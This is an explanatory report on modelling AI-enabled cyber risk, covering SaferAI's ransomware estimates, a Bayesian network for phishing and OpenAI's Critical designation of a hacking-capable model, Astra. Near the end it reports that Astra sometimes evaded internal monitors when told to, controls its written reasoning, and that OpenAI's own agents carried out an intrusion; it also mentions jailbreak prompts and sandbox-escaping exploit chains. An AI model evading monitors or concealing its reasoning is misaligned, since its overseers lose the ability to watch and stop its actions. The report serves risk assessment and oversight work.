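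The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' should usually give a wider range. Some of the nine did this consistently, and others hardly at all (correlations of 0.08 to 0.8). One gave the same answer for every level of AI, and another gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing.

#### Which level a real model has reached

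An AI model rarely solves all the easy tasks and fails all the hard ones, so SaferAI needs a rule for placing it on the difficulty scale. SaferAI used a language model's judgements to rank 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty. The best agent with published results had solved five of them, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks.

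This gives credit for hard tasks, but the agent it describes differs from the real one, which failed 12 of the 14 easiest tasks and solved three that the experts were told to assume it couldn't. If those three are the tasks that matter to a criminal, the estimates will be too low.

### Experts that are language models

The nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, and SaferAI had human answers for only one scenario. For the others, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer in five roles, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. A human specialist then checked for implausible answers.

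On the ransomware scenario, where both groups answered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These errors compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and harm were each 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low ($0.3^3 \approx 0.03$). The human experts did expect a much larger increase in total harm from AI, sometimes more than ten times as large.

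Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but the simulated experts made some mistakes that the human experts mostly avoided. They sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI model, although their instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could. They were also about equally confident at every level of AI ability, while the human experts became less certain as they considered levels further from anything they had seen.

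The simulated experts produced the odd result that AI reduces harm in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. They argued that the AI models of the time could mislead skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also point to a statistical cause. For quantities, SaferAI calculates the average as

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

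Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers runs from 0 to 50, with 10 most likely and a mean of 15. If a simulated expert thinks AI makes no difference but gives a narrower range of 4 to 16, the mean falls to 10. AI then appears to have reduced the number of attackers by a third, although only the width of the range changed. The same fault could be hiding part of the increase in the other simulated scenarios.

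### From the estimates to a yearly loss

To combine the estimates, a program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times. Each run uses only one expert's values, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together, so the spread of totals reflects disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty.

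For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' answers give a most likely loss of $103 million a year if gangs have the best AI of late 2025, with a 90% interval from $9 million to $1.7 billion. If gangs have AI that can solve both benchmarks completely, the most likely loss is $196 million a year, with an interval from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

It would be easy to compare $103 million with the baseline of $102 million and conclude that the AI of late 2025 makes no difference. The two figures aren't comparable, because the baseline is a simple product of most likely values. In a simulation with many uncertain steps, at least one usually comes out low, which makes the most likely total much smaller than that product. A rough comparison is possible if we multiply the simulated experts' most likely values in the same way:

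| Factor | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Harm per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Yearly harm | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

On this calculation, harm rises about two and a half times with the AI of late 2025 and almost sixfold with AI that solves both benchmarks. The dollar totals are only illustrative, because multiplying most likely values doesn't give an average. Models have improved a great deal since late 2025, so the last column may now be more relevant.

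The chance of success accounts for the largest share of the increase, about 60% with the AI of late 2025 and a bit under half with the stronger AI, if two factors that grow by the same proportion get equal credit. The number of gangs comes next in both cases. This ranking depends on who gave the estimates, because the human experts' higher quantities would give more weight to gangs, attempts and harm. Murray and colleagues found that no factor dominated in all nine scenarios and that attempts per attacker was never the largest.

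The wide interval describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. The chance of success contributes most to this uncertainty, as the high end of its range is 34 times the low end. The ratio is 16 for the number of gangs and 8 for attempts.

The comparison between AI models can still be useful with an interval this wide. If there are 30 gangs and not 10, both totals are three times too low, but the ratio between them is the same. SaferAI advises against using the dollar figures for decisions and thinks the results are better suited to comparing risks and setting priorities. That seems right if the simulated experts' errors are similar on both sides of the comparison, but the two odd scenarios give some reason to doubt that they are.

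### Defences as a fixed background

SaferAI assumes that the small firms in this scenario do the basics of security well but little more. This assumption affects the result only through the estimates for each step of the attack. SaferAI estimates that gangs gain administrator rights 70% of the time, partly because only 34% of medium-sized companies use two-factor authentication, compared with 87% of large ones. It estimates that they reach enough of the network 65% of the time, partly because only about a third of British businesses keep a backup disconnected from the internet.

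Each scenario is a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which quantities depend on which others. Such a network can include defences as separate quantities that an analyst could change, but SaferAI's networks include none of these defences that way. To estimate what would happen if every small firm had offline backups, an analyst would have to guess new values for at least two steps, lateral movement and impact, because backups influenced the estimates for both.

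Patching has an even weaker effect. The 60% chance of initial access applies only to firms where a scan has already found a flaw, and SaferAI assumes that gangs will never run short of such firms because there are millions of them. If half the world's small firms fixed their web applications, the calculated loss wouldn't change. This may be close to the truth for a while for gangs that attack whoever is vulnerable, but it means the model can't be used to estimate the benefit of a patching campaign.

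Defenders also don't respond to AI in these scenarios. Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. That justifies delaying the defenders' response, but not leaving it out when calculating yearly losses with much better AI. For example, if firms eventually halved both the chance of initial access and the chance of execution, the $590 million in the table would fall to about $147 million, not far above the baseline. The estimates are therefore best read as the harm AI could do before defenders react.

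SaferAI also leaves out developer safeguards and assumes that every attacker has full use of the AI model. It could multiply the estimates by the chance that an attacker gets such access, but it considers current safeguards too easy to defeat for this to matter much. That judgement is more reasonable for a skilled gang than for the lone amateur in the phishing scenario, where SaferAI found the largest increase from the AI of late 2025.

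### Whether to multiply at all

Critics of this approach object that the factors affect each other, since more profitable attacks attract more criminals. If AI doubles the chance of success and the number of gangs doubles in response, the harm quadruples instead of doubling. Large losses would push firms to spend more on security, and perhaps governments to intervene, which would reduce the harm. The calculation leaves out these opposing reactions, so we can't tell from it whether its estimate is too high or too low.

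SaferAI's researchers largely accept this and think the biggest drawback of their risk models is probably that they are static. They could add mathematical links between the factors, for example between profits and the number of attempts. But the experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates could make the total less accurate.

A more radical suggestion is to give experts a full description of a new AI model and ask them directly how much damage it will do each year. They could then consider profits, defenders' reactions and anything else they thought important, including factors that SaferAI's chain leaves out. One is how many flaws defenders find in their own software with the same AI, which may matter more than any of the nine steps.

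SaferAI's main reply is that people answer narrow questions better. Its experts said so, and some studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that breaking a question into parts improves estimates. Two experts answering a broad question may also have different attacks in mind. A detailed chain shows where they disagree and which factor matters most, so it can help defenders decide what to defend first.

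The critics answer that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, which SaferAI has decided for them by choosing the formula. SaferAI's researchers think some of the disagreement would come from people imagining different scenarios. They also concede that multiplying the answers might cancel out the benefit of asking narrow questions.

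The critics seem to have the better case on estimating the total. In the ransomware baseline, for example, choosing attempts and success rates separately produced a number of successes that matches neither reading of the records. SaferAI has the better case on explanation, because a single figure for yearly damage wouldn't show that recovery costs matter four times as much as ransoms. Each method can also serve as a check on the other. SaferAI would like to collect direct estimates and use them to correct its detailed ones, but so far it has lacked the time and money to get both from experts.

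### Problems that remain open

In September 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published a list of unsolved problems that drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so it is partly a criticism of their own method. The main difficulties include:

- **Unknown ways to fail.** Engineers can list most of the ways in which a reactor might fail. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system that people use in all kinds of settings.
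- **Changing attackers.** Existing methods for estimating cyber risk assume human attackers whose habits are fairly stable. They don't cover AI systems that attack on their own or abilities that change within months.
- **Too many interactions.** Current methods can't handle all the relevant variables and the ways they influence each other, or revise their probabilities as conditions change.
- **Unreliable estimates.** Experts find it hard to give well-calibrated numbers, meaning numbers that turn out right as often as the experts expect.
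- **No agreed test of quality.** It remains unclear how to validate a risk model, or how to keep track of its assumptions as they go out of date.
- **No settled responsibility.** Someone has to build these models, check them, keep them current and decide how much of them to publish.

The lack of a test seems the most serious problem, because without one nobody can tell whether fixing the others has improved the estimates. SaferAI could conceivably test the small-firm scenario by publishing a forecast of next year's ransomware losses from its detailed model alongside the experts' direct estimates, then comparing both with the actual losses. The comparison would be rough, because victims often keep attacks secret and failed attacks leave few records, but it could still reveal a tenfold error. No such test is available for an attack on a power grid, which might happen once in decades.

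Although these problems remain unsolved, the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models already asks developers to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. It doesn't define the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it means. A developer could probably submit a much cruder risk model than SaferAI's, and a regulator would have trouble showing that it fell short of the standard.

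## Uncertain defences: a Bayesian network for phishing

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published by UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in January 2026, recommends Bayesian networks that, unlike SaferAI's, treat defences as separate quantities. The paper's example is phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into opening a harmful file or giving away a password.

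### How a Bayesian network works

Each quantity in a Bayesian network is called a node and has a few possible states, each with a probability. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. A node with no incoming arrows has a starting probability for each state. Every other node has a table of probabilities, with a row for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

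A very small phishing network could have four nodes (all the probabilities in this example are invented). An AI model's writing skill is either ordinary or expert. Its skill affects whether the message is credible or clumsy: an expert model writes a credible message 90% of the time, and an ordinary one 20% of the time. The organisation's email filter is strong with probability 0.7 and otherwise weak. The last node is whether an employee opens the malicious email, which depends on both the message and the filter:

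| Message | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 60% | 5% |
| Clumsy | 20% | 1% |

A credible message therefore works 21.5% of the time:

$$0.3 \times 60\% + 0.7 \times 5\% = 21.5\%$$

The same sum for a clumsy message gives 6.7%. Weighting these two results by how often each kind of model writes a credible message gives a 9.7% chance of success with an ordinary model and a 20% chance with an expert one.

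A capability test affects the first node. If it shows that a new model writes at expert level, the chance of success roughly doubles, from 9.7% to 20%. If every filter were weak, the same result would double the chance from 28% to 56%. The model's improvement adds about 10 percentage points in the first case and 28 in the second, and the test does not show which case applies.

The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. Suppose an employee opens a credible message. A weak filter and an opened message occur together in 18% of all cases ($0.3 \times 0.6$), and a strong filter and an opened message in 3.5% ($0.7 \times 0.05$). The chance that the filter was weak is therefore 18 out of 21.5, or 84%, up from 30% before anyone opened the message. Statisticians call this belief updating, and a computer can do it for every node in a large network at once.

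#### Where the probabilities come from

The Berkeley researchers would combine test results, incident records and expert opinion. One way is to treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a small survey. Suppose experts think 70% of organisations have strong filters, and the analyst gives their opinion the weight of 10 observations. A real survey of 40 organisations then finds 22 with strong filters. The combined estimate is 29 out of 50, or 58%, and the chance that a credible message works rises from 21.5% to 28%. If the analyst had given the experts the weight of 100 observations, the chance would have risen only to 24%. The weight is a judgement, and it matters most when data are scarce.

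Larger networks need many such numbers. In the Berkeley example, the growth in phishing caused by AI has four possible states. If three other nodes with four states each affected it, its table would need 64 rows. The researchers expect filling in the nodes to be the most labour-intensive part of the work, and they acknowledge that there may not be enough data for a complex network. They see Bayesian networks' ability to give meaningful results with little data as an advantage. That advantage is limited, because a network with no data can only work out the consequences of its experts' guesses.

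The network can at least show where experts disagree. SaferAI's researchers claim the same advantage in a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. One expert might say that a credible message works 30% of the time and another might say 12%. Without the network, neither could say why the other was wrong. With it, they might find that they agree about the attack but that one thinks 55% of filters are strong and the other thinks 87% are, and they could then look for data on filters.

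### The phishing variables

The Berkeley network includes nodes for the attacker, the AI model and the defender. These nodes cover the type of attacker, the model's command of language, how credible the message is, the share of attacks that defences detect, and how fast defenders adapt. The final outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

AI could change phishing in four ways. It can produce realistic text, copied websites and fake voices. It can collect personal details about each target and use them in the message. It can send messages, answer replies and adjust the campaign with little human work. All of this could also increase the number of attacks. The Berkeley researchers match each change with evidence that could help set the probabilities:

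| What AI changes | Evidence about attacks | Evidence about defences |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic content | Standard benchmarks; attempts to get past a model's refusals and filters | Attempts to get past email filters and detectors of fake content |
| Personal targeting | Benchmarks; reports on attackers' current methods | Loss of detection accuracy on personalised messages; studies of staff retraining |
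| Automation | Tests of planning, tool use and independent work; black-market prices of AI services | Time needed to contain an attack; how often organisations update their detectors |
| Volume | Past numbers of attacks; attackers' access to strong models; uplift at each skill level | Models' refusal rates; cost of defences and the chance that people apply them properly |

Benchmarks and other capability tests supply only part of this evidence. Most evidence about defences has to come from the organisations under attack, which an AI developer can't test on its own computers. The last column also includes models' refusal rates, which measure a developer safeguard rather than an outside defence. A network can use separate nodes for refusals and outside defences, so an analyst can remove the refusals for a model with public weights and leave the email filters in place.

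#### Turning evidence into probabilities

The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. The count can help estimate how many attacks to expect, but not how much of the increase AI caused. ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, and criminals had other reasons to send more phishing messages.

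The figures on detection need even more care. The Berkeley researchers cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. They also cite a detection system with an accuracy of up to 98.9%. Accuracy is the share of all messages that a system classifies correctly, so it depends on how many of them are phishing. If only 1% are phishing, a filter that lets everything through is 99% accurate. An analyst who entered 98.9% as the share of attacks detected could therefore be badly wrong.

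A good detector also protects only the organisations that use it. If 30% of organisations had one that stopped 97.25% of attacks and the rest had filters that stopped 60%, the average share stopped would be about 71%. The researchers conclude that there is still no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities. This seems to be the main weakness of their proposal, because although the diagram is fairly easy to draw, two competent teams could give its nodes very different numbers.

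#### When AI changes the defence too

Better AI can also affect the filter. Older machine-learning filters have become less effective because they don't adapt, and staff who learned to look for spelling mistakes will miss a well-written message. On the other hand, defenders can use language models to read incoming mail. In the four-node example, suppose a new model has expert writing skill. The total effect then depends on what happens to the filters:

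| What happens to filters | Probability that a filter is strong | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Older filters miss the new messages | 0.5 | 30% |
| Nothing changes | 0.7 | 20% |
| Most organisations install better filters | 0.9 | 9.7% |

With an ordinary model and the original filters, the chance was also 9.7%, so better filters would almost exactly cancel the model's improvement. If the filters get worse, the chance rises twice as much as an analyst would predict by assuming they stay the same. These changes are a good reason to draw an arrow from the AI model to the defence as well as to the attack.

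### From the network to a threshold

The Berkeley researchers want to use these networks to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They criticise AI companies' existing thresholds for using strict yes-or-no limits, vague words such as "meaningful" and unclear baselines. One of the few numerical thresholds comes from Magic, which develops AI for programming. Its 2024 policy sets the threshold at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding an unknown flaw or breaking into critical infrastructure.

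Their own sample threshold concerns how a model's knowledge, use of tools and ease of access change attackers' methods. A model crosses it if these changes outpace cyber defence or amount to a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". The researchers measure cyber defence by how easily defenders can mitigate attacks and recover from them. Phishing falls under social engineering, one of six kinds of attack technique they list under this threshold. The others include finding vulnerabilities and stealing login details.

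Including defences in the threshold is an improvement, because the same model could cross it in one year and not in another as defences change. But the second condition partly undoes this, because a model that dramatically changed attackers' methods would cross the threshold even if defenders kept up. The researchers admit that the wording keeps some of the faults they criticise. They regard the method as their main contribution and the wording as only an example.

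The network's final node could have the states low, medium, high and intolerable, and a company could promise stronger protections if the chance of "intolerable" exceeded, say, 10%. To make this rule usable, someone would have to decide how much harm counts as intolerable and how large a chance of it to accept. The researchers say the first is a decision for society, not a statistical problem, and that the people at risk from AI-enabled attacks will often have little influence over it.

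The phishing network also stops too early to test the sample threshold. Opening a malicious email doesn't necessarily cause a loss, because security software may block the attachment or a colleague may report the message within minutes. The threshold refers to mitigation and recovery, so the network would need further nodes for how quickly defenders contain an intrusion and restore their systems. Without them, it can't distinguish an organisation that recovers in an hour from one that closes for a month.

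### When nobody knows how good the defences are

In the example, a credible message works 60% of the time against a weak filter and 5% of the time against a strong one. With a probability of 0.7 that the filter is strong, the chance of success is 21.5%. But the 0.7 may be little more than a guess. If $p$ is the probability of a strong filter, the chance of success is

$$0.6 - 0.55p$$

If $p$ could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, the chance of success could range from 38% down to 10.5%. The attack and both success rates are fixed, so the entire range comes from not knowing the defences.

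The probability of 0.7 is also ambiguous. It may mean that 70% of organisations have strong filters, as a survey might find, or that all organisations use the same filter and the analyst is 70% confident that it is strong. Both interpretations give 21.5% for a single target, but they give very different results for many targets.

#### One hundred targets

Suppose attackers send credible messages to 100 organisations. If each organisation's filter is strong or weak independently of the others, about 21 or 22 of them will fall for the attack on average. The total will be between 14 and 30 about 95% of the time.

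If all 100 targets share one filter of unknown quality, there is a 70% chance that about 5 fall for the attack and a 30% chance that about 60 do. The average is still 21.5, but the actual total is almost never close to that. A government that planned for the average would prepare for about four times the actual number of victims in the good case and about a third of the actual number in the bad one.

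The difference matters most when help is limited. If emergency teams can handle 30 organisations at once, the chance of having more than 30 victims is about 2% with independent filters and 30% with a shared one. In the bad case, about 30 organisations would get no help, and their losses would probably be larger. The average number of victims does not reflect this risk.

Most real situations fall between these two. Suppose four companies each supply filters to 25 of the organisations, and each company's filter is independently strong with probability 0.7. The chance that all four are weak, so that about 60 organisations fall for the attack, is 0.8%. But the chance that at least one is weak rises from 30% to 76%, so moderate losses become more common. Using more suppliers makes the worst outcome much rarer without changing the average loss.

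Shared weaknesses have already caused large losses. In 2017, WannaCry, a worm (malicious software that spreads by itself), used a single flaw in Windows to reach computers around the world. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* presents a risk model for AI-assisted worms and notes that few published models explain how AI hacking ability leads to harm. CyberCube's *AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* warns insurers that many organisations may come to depend on the same providers of computing power, cloud services and AI models. A failure at one provider could cause losses in several industries at once. This concern is reasonable, although CyberCube benefits from it because it sells risk models to insurers.

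AI filters could create a new weakness of this kind. An attacker who can run the same model that filters an organisation's mail can test messages on it in private. If the filter stops 97.25% of messages and each draft's chance of getting through is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 different drafts gets through is 94%. The attacker could then send that draft to every organisation that uses the filter, so a defence with a high detection rate could fail at all of them on the same day.

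Even when organisations choose their filters independently, the analyst's uncertainty about $p$ affects the estimate for all of them. If $p$ is 0.4, about 38 of the 100 will fall for the attack, and if it is 0.9, only 10 or 11 will. The range of 14 to 30 applies only if $p$ is 0.7.

### Four ways to treat an unknown defence

An evaluator who doesn't know how good the defences are still has to report something. Suppose a developer has promised stronger protections for any model that gives a phishing message more than a 25% chance of success. A false alarm would then mean adding protections when the true chance is lower, and a missed danger would mean not adding them when it is higher. The evaluator has at least four options:

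| Treatment of the filter | Result | Decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume it is weak | 60% | Add protections | Many false alarms |
| Use the best estimate | 21.5% | Do nothing | Missed dangers if filters are worse than expected |
| Report a range | 10.5% to 38% | Depends on which end counts | False alarms if the high end counts, missed dangers if the low end does |
| List assumptions and revise | 21.5%, provided that at least 64% of filters are strong | Do nothing until this fails | Dangers missed until someone notices the failure |

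If every value of $p$ from 0.4 to 0.9 is equally likely, the true chance of success is above 25% in 47% of cases. Doing nothing would therefore miss a danger 47% of the time, and adding protections would be a false alarm 53% of the time. Adding protections is the better choice if a missed danger is even 15% worse than a false alarm. The best estimate of 21.5% makes the margin below 25% look safer than it is.

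#### Assuming the worst

Testing without defenders or filters effectively means assuming the worst, which can be sensible when a missed danger would be catastrophic. But the evaluator then can't tell which attacks defences would stop. Take a second attack that succeeds 30% of the time against weak filters and 2% against strong ones. If the evaluator assumes weak filters, the attack exceeds the 25% limit. But with $p$ between 0.4 and 0.9, its true chance of success is between 5% and 19%, so the alarm is certainly false. A developer that adds protections for both attacks will inconvenience many honest users for little benefit.

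Assuming weak defences doesn't rule out missed dangers either, because the attack itself may be stronger than the test suggests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. In their mathematical model, if tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance of detecting that an AI model has crossed a threshold is

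$$1 - e^{-rd}$$

where $d$ is how far the model is past the threshold and $r$ is the sensitivity of the tests. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the chance is 39% when the model is one unit past the threshold and 86% when it is four units past. Evaluators may therefore notice the crossing only long after it happened.

In the phishing example, if attackers with better tools actually succeeded against weak filters 80% of the time instead of 60%, the best estimate would rise from 21.5% to 27.5%, exceeding the limit with no change in the defences. An evaluator who is cautious about defences but assumes the attack test is accurate may still be too optimistic.

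#### Ranges and bands

A range shows that the decision depends on something nobody has measured. It also avoids the false alarm for the weaker attack, because that attack's whole range is below 25%. But a company that wants to release a model will point to 10.5% and a critic to 38%, so the rule should specify in advance which end of the range counts.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. It recommends broad bands, for example one for each factor of ten, when there are too few data for precise probabilities. With bands of 1–10% and 10–100%, the whole range from 10.5% to 38% falls in the upper band, so the uncertainty about filters wouldn't change the result. Broad bands reflect how little anyone knows, and they work well for deciding which of several risks deserves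 attention first. They are much less useful for a rule with a limit of 25%, which falls inside the upper band.

#### Recording the assumptions

Wisakanto and colleagues also point out that a whole safety assessment may become invalid if its assumptions about protections fail, and that evaluators often don't write these assumptions down. Nobody then knows which assessments to redo when a defence stops working.

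A record is most useful if it states when the decision would change. In the phishing example, the chance of success passes 25% when fewer than about 64% of filters are strong, so "this result holds as long as at least 64% of filters are strong" is more helpful than "we estimate that 70% of filters are strong". The record should also give the estimate's source and date and name someone to check it. Several models' assessments may rely on the same assumption about filters, and a good record would let the developer revise all of them at once.

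This method gives few false alarms, but it depends on somebody noticing the failure quickly. Suppose attackers send credible messages to 1,000 organisations a month, and a new way of disguising them reduces the share of strong filters from 70% to 40%. Successful attacks then rise from 215 to 380 a month. If the developer takes three months to find out, about 500 more attacks will have succeeded than the assessment predicted, and with a fast-spreading worm even a one-day delay could be too long.

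Listing assumptions and reporting a range work well together. A developer could publish the range, act on its high end while the evidence about defences is poor, and relax the protections once a measurement narrows the range. This would produce more false alarms than using the best estimate, but only until someone did the measurement. Relying on the best estimate alone seems hardest to justify, unless the two kinds of error do about the same harm or the estimate is far from the limit.

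### What to measure first

A network can also show which unknown matters most. The analyst varies one number at a time and keeps the others at their best estimates, which is called sensitivity analysis. With plausible ranges for the three numbers in the phishing example, the results are:

| Unknown | Possible values | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Success against weak filters | 50% to 70% | 18.5% to 24.5% |
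| Success against strong filters | 2% to 10% | 19.4% to 25% |
| Probability that a filter is strong | 0.4 to 0.9 | 38% to 10.5% |

The probability of a strong filter changes the answer by 27.5 percentage points, and each of the others changes it by about 6. Better tests of the AI model would mostly narrow the range in the first row. SaferAI's researchers say their method's main limitation is probably its reliance on just two hacking benchmarks, and they are adding evidence from cyber ranges and from transcripts of models' work. In a case like this one, a survey of email filters would help far more.

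The survey wouldn't have to be large. If researchers sent harmless test messages to a random sample of 100 organisations and found that 70 had strong filters, the true share would probably be between 61% and 79%. The chance of success would then be between 17% and 26%, a range about a third as wide as before. With 400 organisations, the chance of success would be between 19% and 24%, which is below the 25% limit. The sample would have to be random, though, because organisations that volunteer for phishing tests probably have better security than the rest.

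A shared filter is much easier to measure, because there is only one to test. If it stops three credible test messages, the probability that it is strong rises from 70% to 97%, assuming that each message is an independent trial. Sending three messages takes very little effort, and the results help show whether 5 or 60 organisations are likely to fall for an attack. The test messages need to resemble what attackers will send next, since a filter that stops last year's phishing may miss messages from a newer model. Someone would therefore have to repeat the test whenever a much better model came out.

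## A threshold defined by hardened targets: OpenAI's Critical cyber level

The 25% limit in the phishing example was invented, but AI companies already use capability thresholds to decide how to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and lists the protections the company promises at each. In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time because of its skill at hacking. Outside defences affected that decision, because OpenAI defines the level by what a model can do to "hardened" targets.

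### What the two levels require

Version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, was in force at the time. For hacking, it sets these levels:

| Level | A model reaches it if it can | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|---|
| High | remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
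| Critical | find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal | Protections during development as well as at release, and no further development until OpenAI has specified which protections would be enough |

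OpenAI intends these levels to address severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The $590 million a year calculated from SaferAI's estimates for ransomware against small firms is hundreds of times smaller than that dollar threshold.

The Critical threshold requires a model to defeat hardened systems, whose owners have closed the known gaps, so the skill needed to reach it rises as defences improve. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model can break into 20 of 40 critical systems, and vendors then fix enough flaws that it can break into only three. Its score on an old benchmark would stay the same, but it could no longer attack "many" hardened systems.

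A hardened target may have no one monitoring it, though. AISI's Zero Energy network was hardened but had no security team, so a model could arguably meet the second Critical condition without facing a defender who responds. The Critical definition also doesn't cover organisations with poor security. The High level partly covers them, since a model that automated attacks on thousands of small clinics would remove a bottleneck to scaling cyberattacks.

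In its table of levels, OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or what separates "reasonably hardened" from "hardened". In a later post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High as including working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", which sounds closer to the Critical wording. By that description, the levels differ mostly in how many systems the model can attack and how much human help it needs.

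For biology, OpenAI measures a model against a baseline rather than a hardened target. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because the date is fixed, the baseline doesn't rise as tools improve. The cyber levels have no fixed date, so "existing bottlenecks" could mean those of 2025 or those that remain after the latest release.

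In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, it said it would "evolve" the framework, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new processes, but the company doesn't appear to have published a third version of the framework. It therefore applied the Critical level under rules it had planned to revise first.

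### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

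OpenAI restricted Astra straight away. It required isolated test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. This resembles assuming the worst about an unknown defence, except that here the model's ability was unknown. Restricting Astra before testing it further was sensible, because the protections took weeks to build and OpenAI could have relaxed them if the tests had been reassuring.

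OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI attributes the slowdown to both Astra and an intrusion by its own agents in July, so it isn't clear how much the threshold alone would have slowed training.

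#### The evidence for the designation

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. The known answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. On this test, Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two unreported flaws.

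Specialists also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a chain of exploits that started when the browser opened a web page file, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence, but it doesn't match the definition point by point:

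| Part of the Critical definition | Evidence in the announcement |
|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | Unknown flaws found and exploited in several tests |
| All severity levels | No breakdown by severity |
| Many hardened critical systems | One browser and one operating system |
| No human intervention | "Expert-led" tests, with no account of how much the experts helped |
| Alternatively, new attacks from start to finish | No example of a complete operation against an organisation |

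OpenAI had to infer the rest. Browsers and operating systems run on so many computers that an exploit for a single product could affect many critical systems. The inference about human help is harder to check, because OpenAI's summary describes exploitation "without a person guiding each step", a looser condition than the framework's "without human intervention".

The designation still seems right. A company that waited for proof of every clause would probably have to build and test attacks on many power grids and hospitals, and a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger at this level. AISI's later finding that Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run supports the second Critical condition, though the evidence is limited because nobody was monitoring the network.

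#### Release two days later

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The company's framework lets it release a Critical model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the level determines what protections the model needs and doesn't by itself forbid release.

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The published exploit results are for the model with Daybreak Blue access. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because attacker models generated the prompts by targeting earlier models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Production filters add protection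 beyond the model's own refusals.

Other programs monitor Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these monitors may also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded internal monitors when testers told it to, and that it can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could.

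The framework called for halting development until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard for protections. The September announcement says the protections must prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws or attacking hardened targets, and must quickly contain harmful actions by the model itself. But it gives no pass mark, so an outsider can't tell whether 91.5% was enough, or whether 80% would have been.

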